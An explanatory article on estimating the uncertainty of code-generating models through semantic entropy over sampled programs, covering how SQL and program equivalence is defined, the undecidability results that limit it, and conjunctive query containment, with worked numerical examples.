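# Measuring uncertainty in code-generating models when program equivalence is hard to decide

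## How disagreement between sampled programs becomes a measure of uncertainty

A code-generating model is a language model that turns a request in ordinary language into a program. When the program is a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, researchers call the task text-to-SQL. The model builds its output piece by piece and draws each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can yield different programs on different runs. If ten runs produce programs that all behave alike, the model's answer is at least stable. If the programs behave differently and the request has only one correct behaviour, some of them must be wrong, and a user has reason to check a program before relying on it.

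Such a signal is most useful when a program can't be checked directly, either by running it on tests or by comparing its output with that of a correct program. Benchmarks supply tests and correct programs, but a person who asks a model for a program usually has no correct version to compare it with. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, note that even existing tests may cover only a limited part of a program's behaviour. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, point out that running the code can also be impractical because a private database or a safe place to execute it is unavailable.

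Wrong code does not always crash. In an example from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213. The query runs without error and its arithmetic is correct, but it misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) warns that silent errors of this sort slip past review and compound in systems that chain many steps together.

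One can also estimate confidence in a program by asking the model how sure it is or by using the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its output. Comparing several outputs requires neither access to those probabilities nor trust in the model's self-report, but it takes more computation to generate and compare the extra samples. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends using agreement between execution results when the need for assurance is high and the overhead of running the queries is acceptable.

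### From answers in ordinary text to programs

Uncertainty can be measured by sampling several programs (the candidates) for the same request, grouping them with an equivalence check, and computing a score from the sizes of the groups, or equivalence classes. An equivalence check is any procedure for deciding whether two candidates behave the same.

This way of measuring uncertainty comes from question answering. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observed in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about wording. In their worked example, three answers to the question of France's capital have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are Paris, Rome and London, the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London",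 the entropy over wordings is also 0.94. But combining the probabilities of the two answers that mean the same thing gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. They called this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

They grouped answers by meaning using DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. Two answers were grouped together only if each implied the other in the context of the question. Checked against hand labels for 300 generated answers, this method was right in 92.7 per cent of cases on one question set and 95.5 per cent on another. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but because equivalence is transitive, each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.

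Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the method and settled on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to judge whether answers meant the same thing. They aimed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. They did not claim to detect errors that a model repeats every time.

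When the method is applied to code, the sampling and scoring stay much the same, but the grouping has to change. A function that returns the largest element of a list can differ by a single character from one that returns the smallest. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two functions appear almost identical both in a text comparison and in CodeBERT, a model that represents pieces of code as points in space and places similar pieces close together. Conversely, two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. The grouping should therefore depend on what the programs do, and Sharma and David treat two programs as equivalent if they behave identically on all possible inputs.

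### Ten candidates for one request

Suppose a model is asked "Which customer ids have placed an order?" and, sampled ten times, writes four different queries. The database has a table of customers, with ids 1, 2 and 3, and a table of orders, with two orders by customer 1 and one by customer 2.

| Query | Copies among the ten | Ids returned |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders` | 3 | 1, 2 |
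| `SELECT id FROM customers WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)` | 3 | 1, 2 |
| `SELECT customer_id FROM orders` | 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| `SELECT id FROM customers` | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The top two queries look different but return the same ids on every database in which `id` is a primary key of the customers table (present and unique in each row) and `customer_id` is a non-null foreign key (every order names an existing customer). The query without `DISTINCT` returns a customer once per order, and the last query returns every customer, including those with no orders. If repeated rows count as a difference, the ten candidates therefore form three equivalence classes of six, three and one, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

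Semantic entropy is the sum, over all classes, of −p ln p, where p is the share of candidates in the class:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.898.

H is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It would be zero if all ten candidates agreed and ln 10, or 2.303, if no two did. Here H is 0.898, and e^0.898 is about 2.5, so the candidates are about as spread out as if the model chose evenly among two and a half behaviours. Authors often rescale H so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means none, which here gives 1 − 0.898/2.303 = 0.61.

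The same shares can be summarized in other ways. Top-class mass is the largest share, 0.6. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a text-to-SQL system, samples 16 candidates, groups them by the results they return and answers with a query from the largest group, on the reasoning that correct queries tend to return the same result while wrong ones tend to return different results. The number of classes, three in the example, is an even cruder summary. The pairwise disagreement rate, 1 − Σp², is the probability that two candidates drawn at random, with replacement, fall in different classes. In the example it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Drawing two distinct candidates instead gives 27 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 0.6, and the difference between the two versions shrinks as the number of candidates grows. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use a more general form, the average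 distance between pairs of answers, which reduces to 1 − Σp² when the only possible distances are zero and one.

These scores can part ways. Compare the example with another set of ten candidates in which six agree and the other four each do something different:

| Score | Formula | Classes of 6, 3, 1 | Classes of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (nats) | −Σ p ln p | 0.898 | 1.228 |
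| Top-class mass | largest p | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Number of classes | count | 3 | 5 |
| Pairwise disagreement rate | 1 − Σp² | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Top-class mass does not depend on how the candidates outside the largest class are divided. The number of classes does not reflect their sizes. It is three for the running example and would also be three if eight candidates agreed and the other two matched neither them nor each other.

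All four scores treat two outputs as either equivalent or not. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues object that this ignores near-matches, so "apple" is as distinct from "granny smith" as from "house". They instead compute an entropy from graded similarities. Ren and colleagues do something similar for code, measuring similarity as the fraction of test inputs on which two programs behave identically. The case for grading is weaker for code in one respect, since a query that returns the right result on nearly every database is still wrong.

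None of the four scores refers to a particular candidate. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a request from confidence in one answer. In the running example, the entropy is 0.898 whether the user sees one of the six agreeing queries or the odd one that lists every customer, but the share of candidates that agree with the displayed query is 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Venkat and Anjali prove that reordering the samples never changes the entropy, because it depends only on the sizes of the classes. In their measurements, however, entropy and the share of agreeing candidates ranked answers almost equally well when both used the same rule for matching results.

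A less obvious choice concerns the weights. Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer. Farquhar and colleagues also tried plain counting, as in the example above, and found that it performed similarly. For programs, counting has a further advantage, because the probability of a long text is a product of many factors below one and shrinks towards zero. Sharma and David give a telling case. The task was to count passengers over 60 from strings in which two particular characters hold the age, and three programs sampled from CodeGen, an older open model, each read different wrong characters. The normalised probabilities were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. With those weights the formula for H yields about 0.005, close to certainty, for three programs that are all wrong in different ways. Counting yields ln 3, or 1.10. (Sharma and David themselves report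 7.4 for this case, from a formula that omits the factor p in front of the logarithm.)

The method also needs a rule for candidates that fail to run. Sharma and David put each invalid program in its own class, which raises the entropy, whereas *ReToolSQL* discards queries that fail or return nothing before grouping the rest.

Bouchard and colleagues found that five extra samples per request gave most of the benefit of ten. The sampling has to be random, because a model that always chooses its most likely next token produces the same program each time, and every score would then indicate perfect agreement.

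### How to tell whether a score is any good

Researchers evaluate these scores on benchmarks where they can check which programs are correct. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. For code, *Code Is More Than Text* reports an average of 0.696 for the strongest method borrowed from ordinary text and 0.776 for a combination of signals designed for programs. Methods with AUROCs in this range are useful for sorting answers, but they still rank many incorrect programs above correct ones.

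Calibration is a different property, which a score has if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, though it cannot separate good answers from bad. A score can also rank answers well without being a probability. The top-class mass of 0.6 in the running example estimates how often the model produces that behaviour, and whether such answers are right 60 per cent of the time must be tested. Bouchard and colleagues found calibration errors for rescaled entropy between 0.04 and 0.15 on a set of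 Python problems, and between 0.16 and 0.22 on a set of Java problems. A user who wants probabilities should therefore expect to fit them on labelled examples from the task at hand, as Mbacke and colleagues propose.

The most practical measure is a system's accuracy when it answers only if its confidence passes a threshold. In one experiment on trivia questions, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy from 62 to around 90 per cent by keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty.

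### The dependence on the equivalence check

Every score described so far depends on how the equivalence check groups programs into classes. Bouchard and colleagues measured how much the choice of check matters. They grouped programs with DeBERTa, as in the original work on text, and then with a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs on all valid inputs. DeBERTa put all the candidates into a single class for more than 80 per cent of the Python and SQL requests. Entropy was therefore zero for those requests, whether the programs were correct or incorrect. On Python, the AUROC of entropy with DeBERTa was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five code-generating models. With the general-purpose model as judge, it was between 0.83 and 0.86 for all five. Switching from entropy to the number of classes while keeping the same judge changed the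 Python figures by less than 0.01.

Sharma and David saw the same thing with a different check that analyses the programs' logic. On easy problems, the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed was −0.56 with their method and −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, with the grouping method for ordinary text.

In ordinary text, the right grouping can be a matter of judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which their judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, so their method measured uncertainty where most readers would see none. Programs have an exact criterion, identical behaviour on every input, but no algorithm can decide it for all pairs of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A practical check therefore works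 only for some programs, leaves some pairs unresolved or makes mistakes, which changes the shares p.

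## What counts as the same program or the same query

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every legal input. For a query, the input is a whole database. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a tool for comparing SQL queries, calls two queries equivalent if they return the same result on every database, up to a chosen size, that fits the schema and satisfies the integrity constraints. The schema lists the tables, their columns and each column's type. Integrity constraints are rules that every legal database must satisfy, such as primary and foreign keys.

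Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, give a version for programs in general. Before comparing programs P and Q, one fixes an input domain D, a rule O for what counts as visible in a run, a set of assumptions about the surroundings (files, libraries, clocks) and a policy for runs that take too long. Relative to those choices, P and Q are equivalent if

O(P(x)) = O(Q(x)) for every x in D.

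Kachroo and colleagues require the choices to be fixed before the comparison starts, since otherwise anyone could change them afterwards to explain away a disagreement. The text of the two programs does not determine any of these choices.

### Duplicates, order and columns

A query returns a table, and there are three common ways to decide whether two tables are the same. Set semantics ignores duplicate rows. Bag semantics counts how often each row occurs but ignores the order of the rows. List semantics also compares the order. In the running example, the query with `DISTINCT` returned 1, 2 and the plain query on the orders table returned 1, 1, 2. These results are equal as sets but different as bags.

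*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026), a system that proves queries equivalent, defends the set reading by arguing that real tables seldom contain duplicate rows and that people usually treat any that occur as errors. That is a fair description of stored tables, but a query can create duplicates from a table that has none, as the plain query does by keeping only the customer's id. Duplicates can also change numbers inside a query. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) describes a customer who places one $1,000 order containing a laptop and a phone. A query that joins orders to items and then sums the order amounts reports $2,000, because the join yields one row per item. Another candidate that only checks whether the order contains an electronic item would report $1,000, and the two results differ under every reading of the final table.

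Benchmarks differ on whether row order and duplicates matter. According to *UniQL* (2026), scoring in the style of BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, compares results as sets, which ignores both. *UniQL* itself counts duplicates and checks order when the query explicitly requests it. *PolySQL* (2026) compares results as lists if the reference query, the human-written query treated as correct, contains `ORDER BY`, and otherwise as bags, which count duplicates but ignore order. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) shows how always comparing order can reject a correct query. If the reference query returns products by id only because the database stores them that way, a correct query that returns the same products in another order fails the comparison.

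Columns raise similar problems. He, Zhao and colleagues ignore column names but compare values position by position, so two queries that return surname and first name in opposite orders count as different. *ABISS* (2026) matches columns by their content, so their order does not matter. It also accepts extra columns, and *PolySQL* discards them. That is reasonable when grading an answer against a reference, but it does not work for grouping candidates. Suppose A returns ids, B returns ids and names, and C returns ids and cities. B and C both pass when A is the reference, but A and C both fail when B is the reference, because they lack the names. Equivalence classes require a rule that gives the same result in both directions, which this one does not. Accepting a pair whenever either result contains the other's columns would make the rule symmetric, but A would then match both B and C while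 B and C would not match each other.

### Ties and missing values

A query with `LIMIT`, which keeps only a given number of rows, can return different results on the same database. For example, the request "Which customer placed the most recent order?" could be written as `SELECT customer_id FROM orders ORDER BY order_date DESC LIMIT 1`. If customers 1 and 2 both ordered on the last day, the database may return either. PostgreSQL's official documentation, *LIMIT and OFFSET*, warns that without a unique ordering the user gets an unpredictable subset of the rows, and that this is not a bug. The query therefore lacks the single result per database that the definition of equivalence assumes.

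He, Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by making sorting deterministic, even for ties, and leaving `LIMIT` out of their supported language. Gadgil and colleagues also leave out `LIMIT`, and in their model `ORDER BY` has no effect on the result. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (2026) accepts any row that ties with the expected one at the cut-off. Its rule depends on a classifier that predicts from the question whether order matters, and the comparison is too lenient when the classifier wrongly predicts that it doesn't. *ABISS* accepts rows with equal sort keys in any order and checks its reference queries for results that depend on how ties are broken, but the check misses a `LIMIT` inside a subquery.

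Missing values cause subtler trouble. SQL marks them with NULL, and a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false but unknown, a third truth value. A `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if its condition is true. Aref and colleagues give three standard ways of listing the values in table R that do not occur in table S, using `NOT IN`, `NOT EXISTS` and `EXCEPT`. Without NULLs all three agree. If R holds 1 and NULL and S holds only NULL, they return three different results:

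- `NOT IN` returns nothing, because the database cannot tell whether 1 differs from the missing value.
- `NOT EXISTS` returns both rows of R, because the search for a match in S never finds one.
- `EXCEPT` returns 1, because set operations treat two NULLs as the same value.

Whether two SQL queries are equivalent can depend on whether the databases considered may contain NULLs. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) discusses a pair of queries that had been used as an easy example of equivalence for an earlier system, HoTTSQL. On a table that holds a single NULL, one query returns nothing and the other returns the NULL. HoTTSQL's proof is correct for the databases it considers, which contain no NULLs. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) criticizes such models for proving equivalences that are false in real databases. How often this matters in practice is less clear. Aref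 and colleagues report that replacing SQL's three-valued logic with ordinary true-or-false logic would leave all but one of the queries in two standard database benchmarks unchanged, but experts wrote those queries, and a model may write its candidates less carefully.

### Which databases are legal

In the running example, the `DISTINCT` query on orders and the query that selects customers with `IN` are equivalent only because of the key constraints. Those constraints amount to three rules, and dropping any one of them allows a tiny database on which the queries return different results.

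| Rule dropped | Ids in customers | Customer ids in orders | `DISTINCT` query | `IN` query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order names an existing customer | 1 | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 1 |
| Customer ids are unique | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| No order lacks a customer id | 1 | 1, NULL | 1, NULL | 1 |

The database with the repeated customer id separates the queries only if duplicates count. The other two separate them under set semantics as well.

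He, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the constraints matter. They paired almost 24,000 queries that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice site, with correct queries for the same problems. With the constraints applied, their tool found, for 3,586 pairs, a database on which the two queries gave different outputs. Running the queries confirmed all but two of these results, and those two exposed a bug in MySQL. Without the constraints, the tool reported differences for 11,390 pairs, but only 2,754 of them, about 24 per cent, were genuine. In the rest, the database violated a constraint or the two queries gave the same output.

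Even with a full list of constraints, one has to decide which to trust. A schema can declare a foreign key that nobody has checked against the data. Gadgil and colleagues point out that Microsoft's SQL Server marks such keys as untrusted and doesn't use them to simplify queries. Software can also infer constraints from existing data, but new data may violate them. If orphaned orders exist, the `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries return different results, even if the schema declares a foreign key.

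### Crashes, time, rounding and side effects

A program in a general-purpose language can crash instead of returning a value, and there is no agreed way to compare two crashes. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, run each candidate on ten generated inputs and group candidates that return the same value or raise the same type of error on each input. Three candidates that all crash with the same error on every input therefore form one class, with an entropy of zero. Sharma and David's earlier rule puts each invalid program in its own class, so three programs that fail to run would have the highest possible entropy. When He, Sharma and David measure the distance between two classes, however, they do not treat matching errors as full agreement. An input on which both programs fail with the same error adds 0.6 to the total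 before averaging, compared with 1 for two different values and 0 for two equal ones.

A program may also never finish, so in practice the check needs a time limit. He, Sharma and David use 0.2 seconds per input. A program that exceeds the limit may be in an endless loop or about to finish, and no general procedure can determine which. Running time is not normally part of the output, so a slow sorting program and a fast one are equivalent. With a time limit, the check can treat them as different, because on a long enough list only the fast program finishes in time.

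Rounding errors can make it hard to judge whether two programs are equivalent. Kachroo and colleagues describe two programs that add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction and that a published benchmark labels equivalent. For 10/3 and n = 16, one program does long division, adds sixteen threes and returns 48. The other converts the fraction to a floating-point number, whose sixteenth decimal digit is a 5, and returns 50. Allowing for small errors in the output would not help, because the tiny rounding error changes the whole-number result by 2. A tolerance also makes it hard to group programs consistently. If values within 0.05 of each other count as equal, 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, but 1.00 does not match 1.08, so the classes can depend on the order in which the check compares the candidates.

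Side effects are changes that a program makes outside its return value, such as writing a file or sending a message. In an example from Django, a Python web framework, Kachroo and colleagues compare two versions of a routine that renames a database record. Both return nothing, so comparing their return values shows no difference. But after a successful rename, one clears a whole cache and the other clears only the part for the default database.

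What counts as visible depends on the purpose of the comparison. Gadgil and colleagues also use their prover to detect attacks in which a user inserts extra code into a query. If the inserted code changes only the order of the rows, the prover classifies the altered query as equivalent to the original. They call this a false negative for security, even though the theorem is correct for sets of rows.

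### Tasks with several right outputs

Some requests have more than one correct answer. Two routes between the same points may tie for shortest, and a set of jobs may have several orderings that put each job after the ones it depends on. Two correct candidates can therefore return different routes or orderings, and an exact comparison of outputs puts them in different classes. The score then indicates uncertainty even though every candidate does what the user asked.

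He, Sharma and David encountered this problem on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that includes random operations and specifications with many valid outputs. Instead of comparing outputs, they grouped programs by which conditions of the specification each satisfied. Their best score had an AUROC of 0.668, against 0.844 for the same model on competition problems, where they compared outputs exactly. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the grouping method alone. For the route problem, the conditions might be that the route is connected and that it is as short as possible. All correct programs would then share a class, but two programs that return different routes, both connected and too long, would also be grouped together. Someone also has to supply the conditions, which brings the method closer to checking correctness directly.

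One can repair the definition by calling two programs equivalent if they have the same set of possible outputs for every legal input. If every possible output of P is also a possible output of Q, but not the other way round, P is a refinement of Q. For example, adding `customer_id` as a second sorting key to the query for the most recent order means that a tie always goes to the lowest id. The new query refines the old one and can safely replace it, since any answer it gives was already possible. The reverse replacement can break a program that relies on the tie-break. Compiler checkers such as Alive2, which Kachroo and colleagues cite, prove refinement because an optimised program need not keep every output that the original allowed.

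A program can also differ from a correct one and still satisfy the request. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 software fixes that had passed their projects' tests. The fixes came from a code agent, a model that edits and runs code over many steps, and 94 of them behaved differently from the human-written fix on at least one input. The researchers do not count all 94 as errors, because a difference from the human-written fix does not by itself show that the agent failed to resolve the reported issue. When a request is ambiguous, candidates can differ without being wrong because they follow different reasonable readings of it. Two equivalent candidates can share a mistake, so equivalence does not imply correctness.

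### Similar text and typical inputs

Gadgil and colleagues give an example in which comparing the texts of two queries does not show whether they are equivalent. One query lists the groups in a table of measurements, and the other adds the condition `HAVING AVG(x*x) >= AVG(x)*AVG(x)`. The condition removes nothing, because the difference between the two sides is the variance of x, which cannot be negative. Their proof treats x as an exact number that is never missing. If x may be NULL, the condition is unknown for a group with only NULLs, so the second query drops that group. Rounding can also remove a group. In double-precision arithmetic with a plain running sum, a group of three rows that all hold 0.1 fails the condition because the left side is computed as very slightly smaller than the right. The query texts are the same in all three settings, so whether the queries are equivalent depends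 on the declared inputs and arithmetic.

Agreement on typical inputs is also weaker than equivalence. Suppose a request asks for everyone in one constituency who is old enough to vote, and one generated query tests for `age >= 18` while another tests for `age > 18`. As Gadgil and colleagues note, random test data reveals this kind of error only if it includes someone exactly on the boundary who meets all the other conditions. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and people evenly over 600 constituencies, a random row has a 1 in 60,000 chance of distinguishing the queries, and a test database of 1,000 rows has a less than 2 per cent chance. A real electoral register would almost certainly distinguish them, so which inputs are typical depends on where they come from.

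### One set of candidates, four readings

All of these choices affect the uncertainty score. In the running example, the ten candidates are three copies of the `DISTINCT` query, three of the `IN` query, three of the plain query and one query that lists every customer. Their scores under two comparison rules and two input domains are as follows.

| Duplicates | Key constraints | Class sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Top-class mass |
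|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Hold | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.6 |
| Ignored | Hold | 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.9 |
| Count | Not assumed | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.314 | 0.3 |
| Ignored | Not assumed | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.6 |

Entropy varies fourfold even though the candidates stay the same and every equivalence check is correct. Two of the settings give the same value, 0.898, but group the queries differently. When duplicates count and the constraints hold, the class of six contains the `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries. When duplicates are ignored and the constraints are not assumed, it contains the `DISTINCT` query and the plain one. An uncertainty score therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated input domain, set of observables and rule for comparing them.

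A tool's verdict can also depend on whether duplicate rows count. Gadgil and colleagues proved two queries equivalent under set semantics, which ignores duplicates, but a checker that counts duplicates reported the queries as different. The researchers attribute the conflict to this difference in semantics, not to a defect in either tool.

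## Which equivalence questions an algorithm can settle

Once the input domain, the observables and the comparison rule are fixed, two candidates are either equivalent or not. Whether an algorithm can always determine this depends on the language they are written in. A problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers yes or no in every case after finitely many steps. Equivalence is undecidable for programs in general and for SQL, but decidable for several restricted classes of both.

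### Programs in general

The proof for programs starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program A stops when it runs on an input i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every A and i. If one could, someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is impossible.

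Now suppose that someone has an equivalence checker that is always right. Take any A and i, and write two programs:

- P takes a number n, runs A on i, discards the result and returns 0.
- Q takes a number n and returns 0 at once.

If A stops on i, P returns 0 for every n and is equivalent to Q. If A runs forever, P never returns anything and is not equivalent to Q. Checking whether P and Q are equivalent would therefore determine whether A stops on i. No algorithm can do that for every A and i, so no such checker exists.

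Equivalence remains undecidable even for programs that always finish, so the rarity of infinite loops in sampled programs doesn't remove the problem. We can change P so that, on input n, it runs A on i for at most n steps, then returns 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. P and Q now finish on every input, and they are equivalent exactly if A never stops on i.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1951. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on its text or speed. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the same construction. If a program that never stops lacks the property and a program B has it, then a program that runs A on i and afterwards does whatever B does has the property exactly when A stops on i. If a program that never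 stops has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property. Being equivalent to a particular correct program is a property of this kind, so equivalence stays undecidable even when one of the two programs is fixed.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, which one can answer by reading it, or about its first million steps, which one can answer by running it. The theorem also applies only to languages that can express every computation, so it does not apply to the core of SQL.

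### SQL queries

The core operations of SQL, known as relational algebra, are selecting rows, choosing columns, joining tables, and taking unions and differences. A query built from them always finishes on a finite database, so the proof for SQL is indirect and uses logic.

A statement in first-order logic describes tables using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". An example is "for every order there is a customer with the id it names". Checking whether a given finite database satisfies such a statement is routine, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every such statement, whether at least one finite database satisfies it.

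The proof stores a computation in a database. Take a Turing machine M, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One table puts a set of points in order, and these points serve both as moments in time and as positions on the tape. Other tables record the symbol at each position at each moment, the position of M's reading head and M's internal state. A first-order statement can then require that

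- the first moment shows M at the start of an empty tape,
- each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and
- M reaches a halting state at some moment.

Some finite database satisfies the statement exactly when M stops, in which case the record of M's run is one such database. An algorithm for Trakhtenbrot's question would therefore solve the halting problem.

Relational algebra can turn any such statement into a query that returns a row if the database satisfies the statement and nothing otherwise. Lanzinger (2024), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem*, describes the consequence for query optimisation. A database system could save work by replacing a query that can never return a row with an empty result, but no algorithm can recognise all such queries. A query never returns a row exactly when it is equivalent to one that ends in `WHERE FALSE`, so an algorithm that decided equivalence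 would recognise them all. Equivalence of relational-algebra queries is therefore undecidable too.

Considering only finite databases affects which queries are equivalent. Krötzsch (2018), in *Database Theory*, gives a statement that only an infinite table can satisfy: each value has exactly one partner, no two values share a partner, and some value is not the partner of any value. The whole numbers from 0 upwards satisfy it if each number's partner is the next number, which leaves 0 as no number's partner. A table with n values cannot satisfy it, because the n different partners would have to come from only n − 1 values. A query that tests for this pattern is therefore equivalent, on every real database, to one that always returns nothing, but a proof method that also covers infinite tables cannot prove this equivalence.

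### Confirming a difference and confirming equivalence

No algorithm can decide equivalence for all SQL queries, but a simple search will eventually find a difference between two queries if one exists. It runs both queries on each finite database, from the smallest upwards, and compares the results. If the queries are equivalent, the search never ends, so it never confirms that they are.

A search for proofs cannot completely fill this gap. Suppose a correct set of mechanical proof rules could prove every equivalent pair of queries equivalent. An algorithm could then alternate between searching for a proof and searching for a database on which the two queries return different results. Every pair has one or the other, so the algorithm would always finish and decide equivalence. Since equivalence is undecidable, any correct set of rules leaves some equivalent pairs without a proof.

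No algorithm can calculate, for every pair of queries, how large a database must be checked before it is safe to stop looking for a difference. Suppose a computable formula gave a size N for any two queries, such that if the queries differ, they differ on some database with at most N rows. The result of a relational algebra query depends only on which values in the database equal each other or a constant in the query, so there are finitely many cases to test at each size. Testing them all up to N would decide equivalence, which is undecidable, so no such formula exists. Bounded verification, which checks all databases up to a fixed size, therefore cannot in general rule out a difference on larger ones. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes queries that pass such a check as equivalent for tables within the bound.

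If two programs always finish, running both on one input after another will eventually expose any difference between them, but it can't confirm that they are equivalent when there are infinitely many possible inputs. If one program may run forever, this method may not confirm even a difference, because no amount of waiting shows that the program will never return the other's result.

A tool with a time limit therefore needs three outcomes: a proof of equivalence, an input that shows a difference, and no verdict. An and Rigger's tool in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) reports only genuine differences but misses some, which they call generally unavoidable for a tool that terminates. A grouping method without the third outcome must treat unresolved pairs either as equivalent, which risks false merges (different programs in one class), or as different, which risks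 false splits (equivalent programs in separate classes). Any procedure that always answers yes or no, including a language model that judges equivalence, must be wrong on some pairs.

### Conjunctive queries

The best-known decidable class is conjunctive queries, which join tables using equality conditions linked by `AND`. They contain no `OR`, negation, inequality or aggregation such as a sum. *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Merlin, 1977) introduced the class and proved that each conjunctive query has a unique smallest equivalent.

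The `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries of the running example belong to this class if duplicates are ignored. Written as rules, with Orders(o, c) meaning that customer c placed order o, they are

Distinct(c) ← Orders(o, c)

In(c) ← Customers(c), Orders(o, c)

Query A is contained in query B if, on every database, B returns every row that A returns. Two queries are equivalent under set semantics if each is contained in the other. The test for whether In is contained in Distinct is to look for a containment mapping from Distinct to In. This mapping replaces the variables of Distinct with variables of In so that the output c stays c and every condition of Distinct becomes a condition of In. Leaving o and c unchanged works because Orders(o, c) is already a condition of In, so In is contained in Distinct. The reverse test fails because a mapping from In to Distinct would have to turn Customers(c) into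 a condition of Distinct, which has no condition on the Customers table.

The failed test also yields a counterexample. Treating the variables of Distinct as values and its conditions as rows gives a database with one order o by customer c and an empty customers table. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture notes *Query Containment* call this the canonical database. Distinct returns c on it, and In returns nothing. If Distinct were contained in In, In would also have to return c, and the rows it used would define a containment mapping. The same reasoning applies to any two conjunctive queries, so checking containment in each direction takes only one small database.

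The foreign key rules out this counterexample. To include the key in the test, we add Customers(c), the condition the key guarantees, to Distinct. The two queries are then identical. This procedure, called the chase, ends for many sets of constraints but can run forever for others.

Finding a containment mapping is NP-complete. A proposed mapping is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If each query has five conditions, there are at most 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to match them, but with fifteen each there are up to 15¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷. Krötzsch (2019) notes in *Database Theory* that the input is only the two queries, which are small, and that the test takes polynomial time if the query to be mapped has a tree-like structure.

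The problem can become harder as the query language grows. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) states that it stays NP-complete under set semantics when unions of conjunctive queries are allowed. Allowing conditions that two values differ moves it one level higher, to a class called Π₂ᵖ. Roughly, the check must then find a mapping for every way the variables could coincide, instead of just one mapping.

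### When duplicates count

Consider a third query that joins the orders table to itself:

Twice(c) ← Orders(o, c), Orders(p, c)

Under set semantics, Twice is equivalent to Distinct. The mapping from Twice to Distinct sends both o and p to o, and the mapping the other way leaves o as it is. Without `DISTINCT`, however, a customer with three orders appears three times in the simple query's result and nine times in the self-join's.

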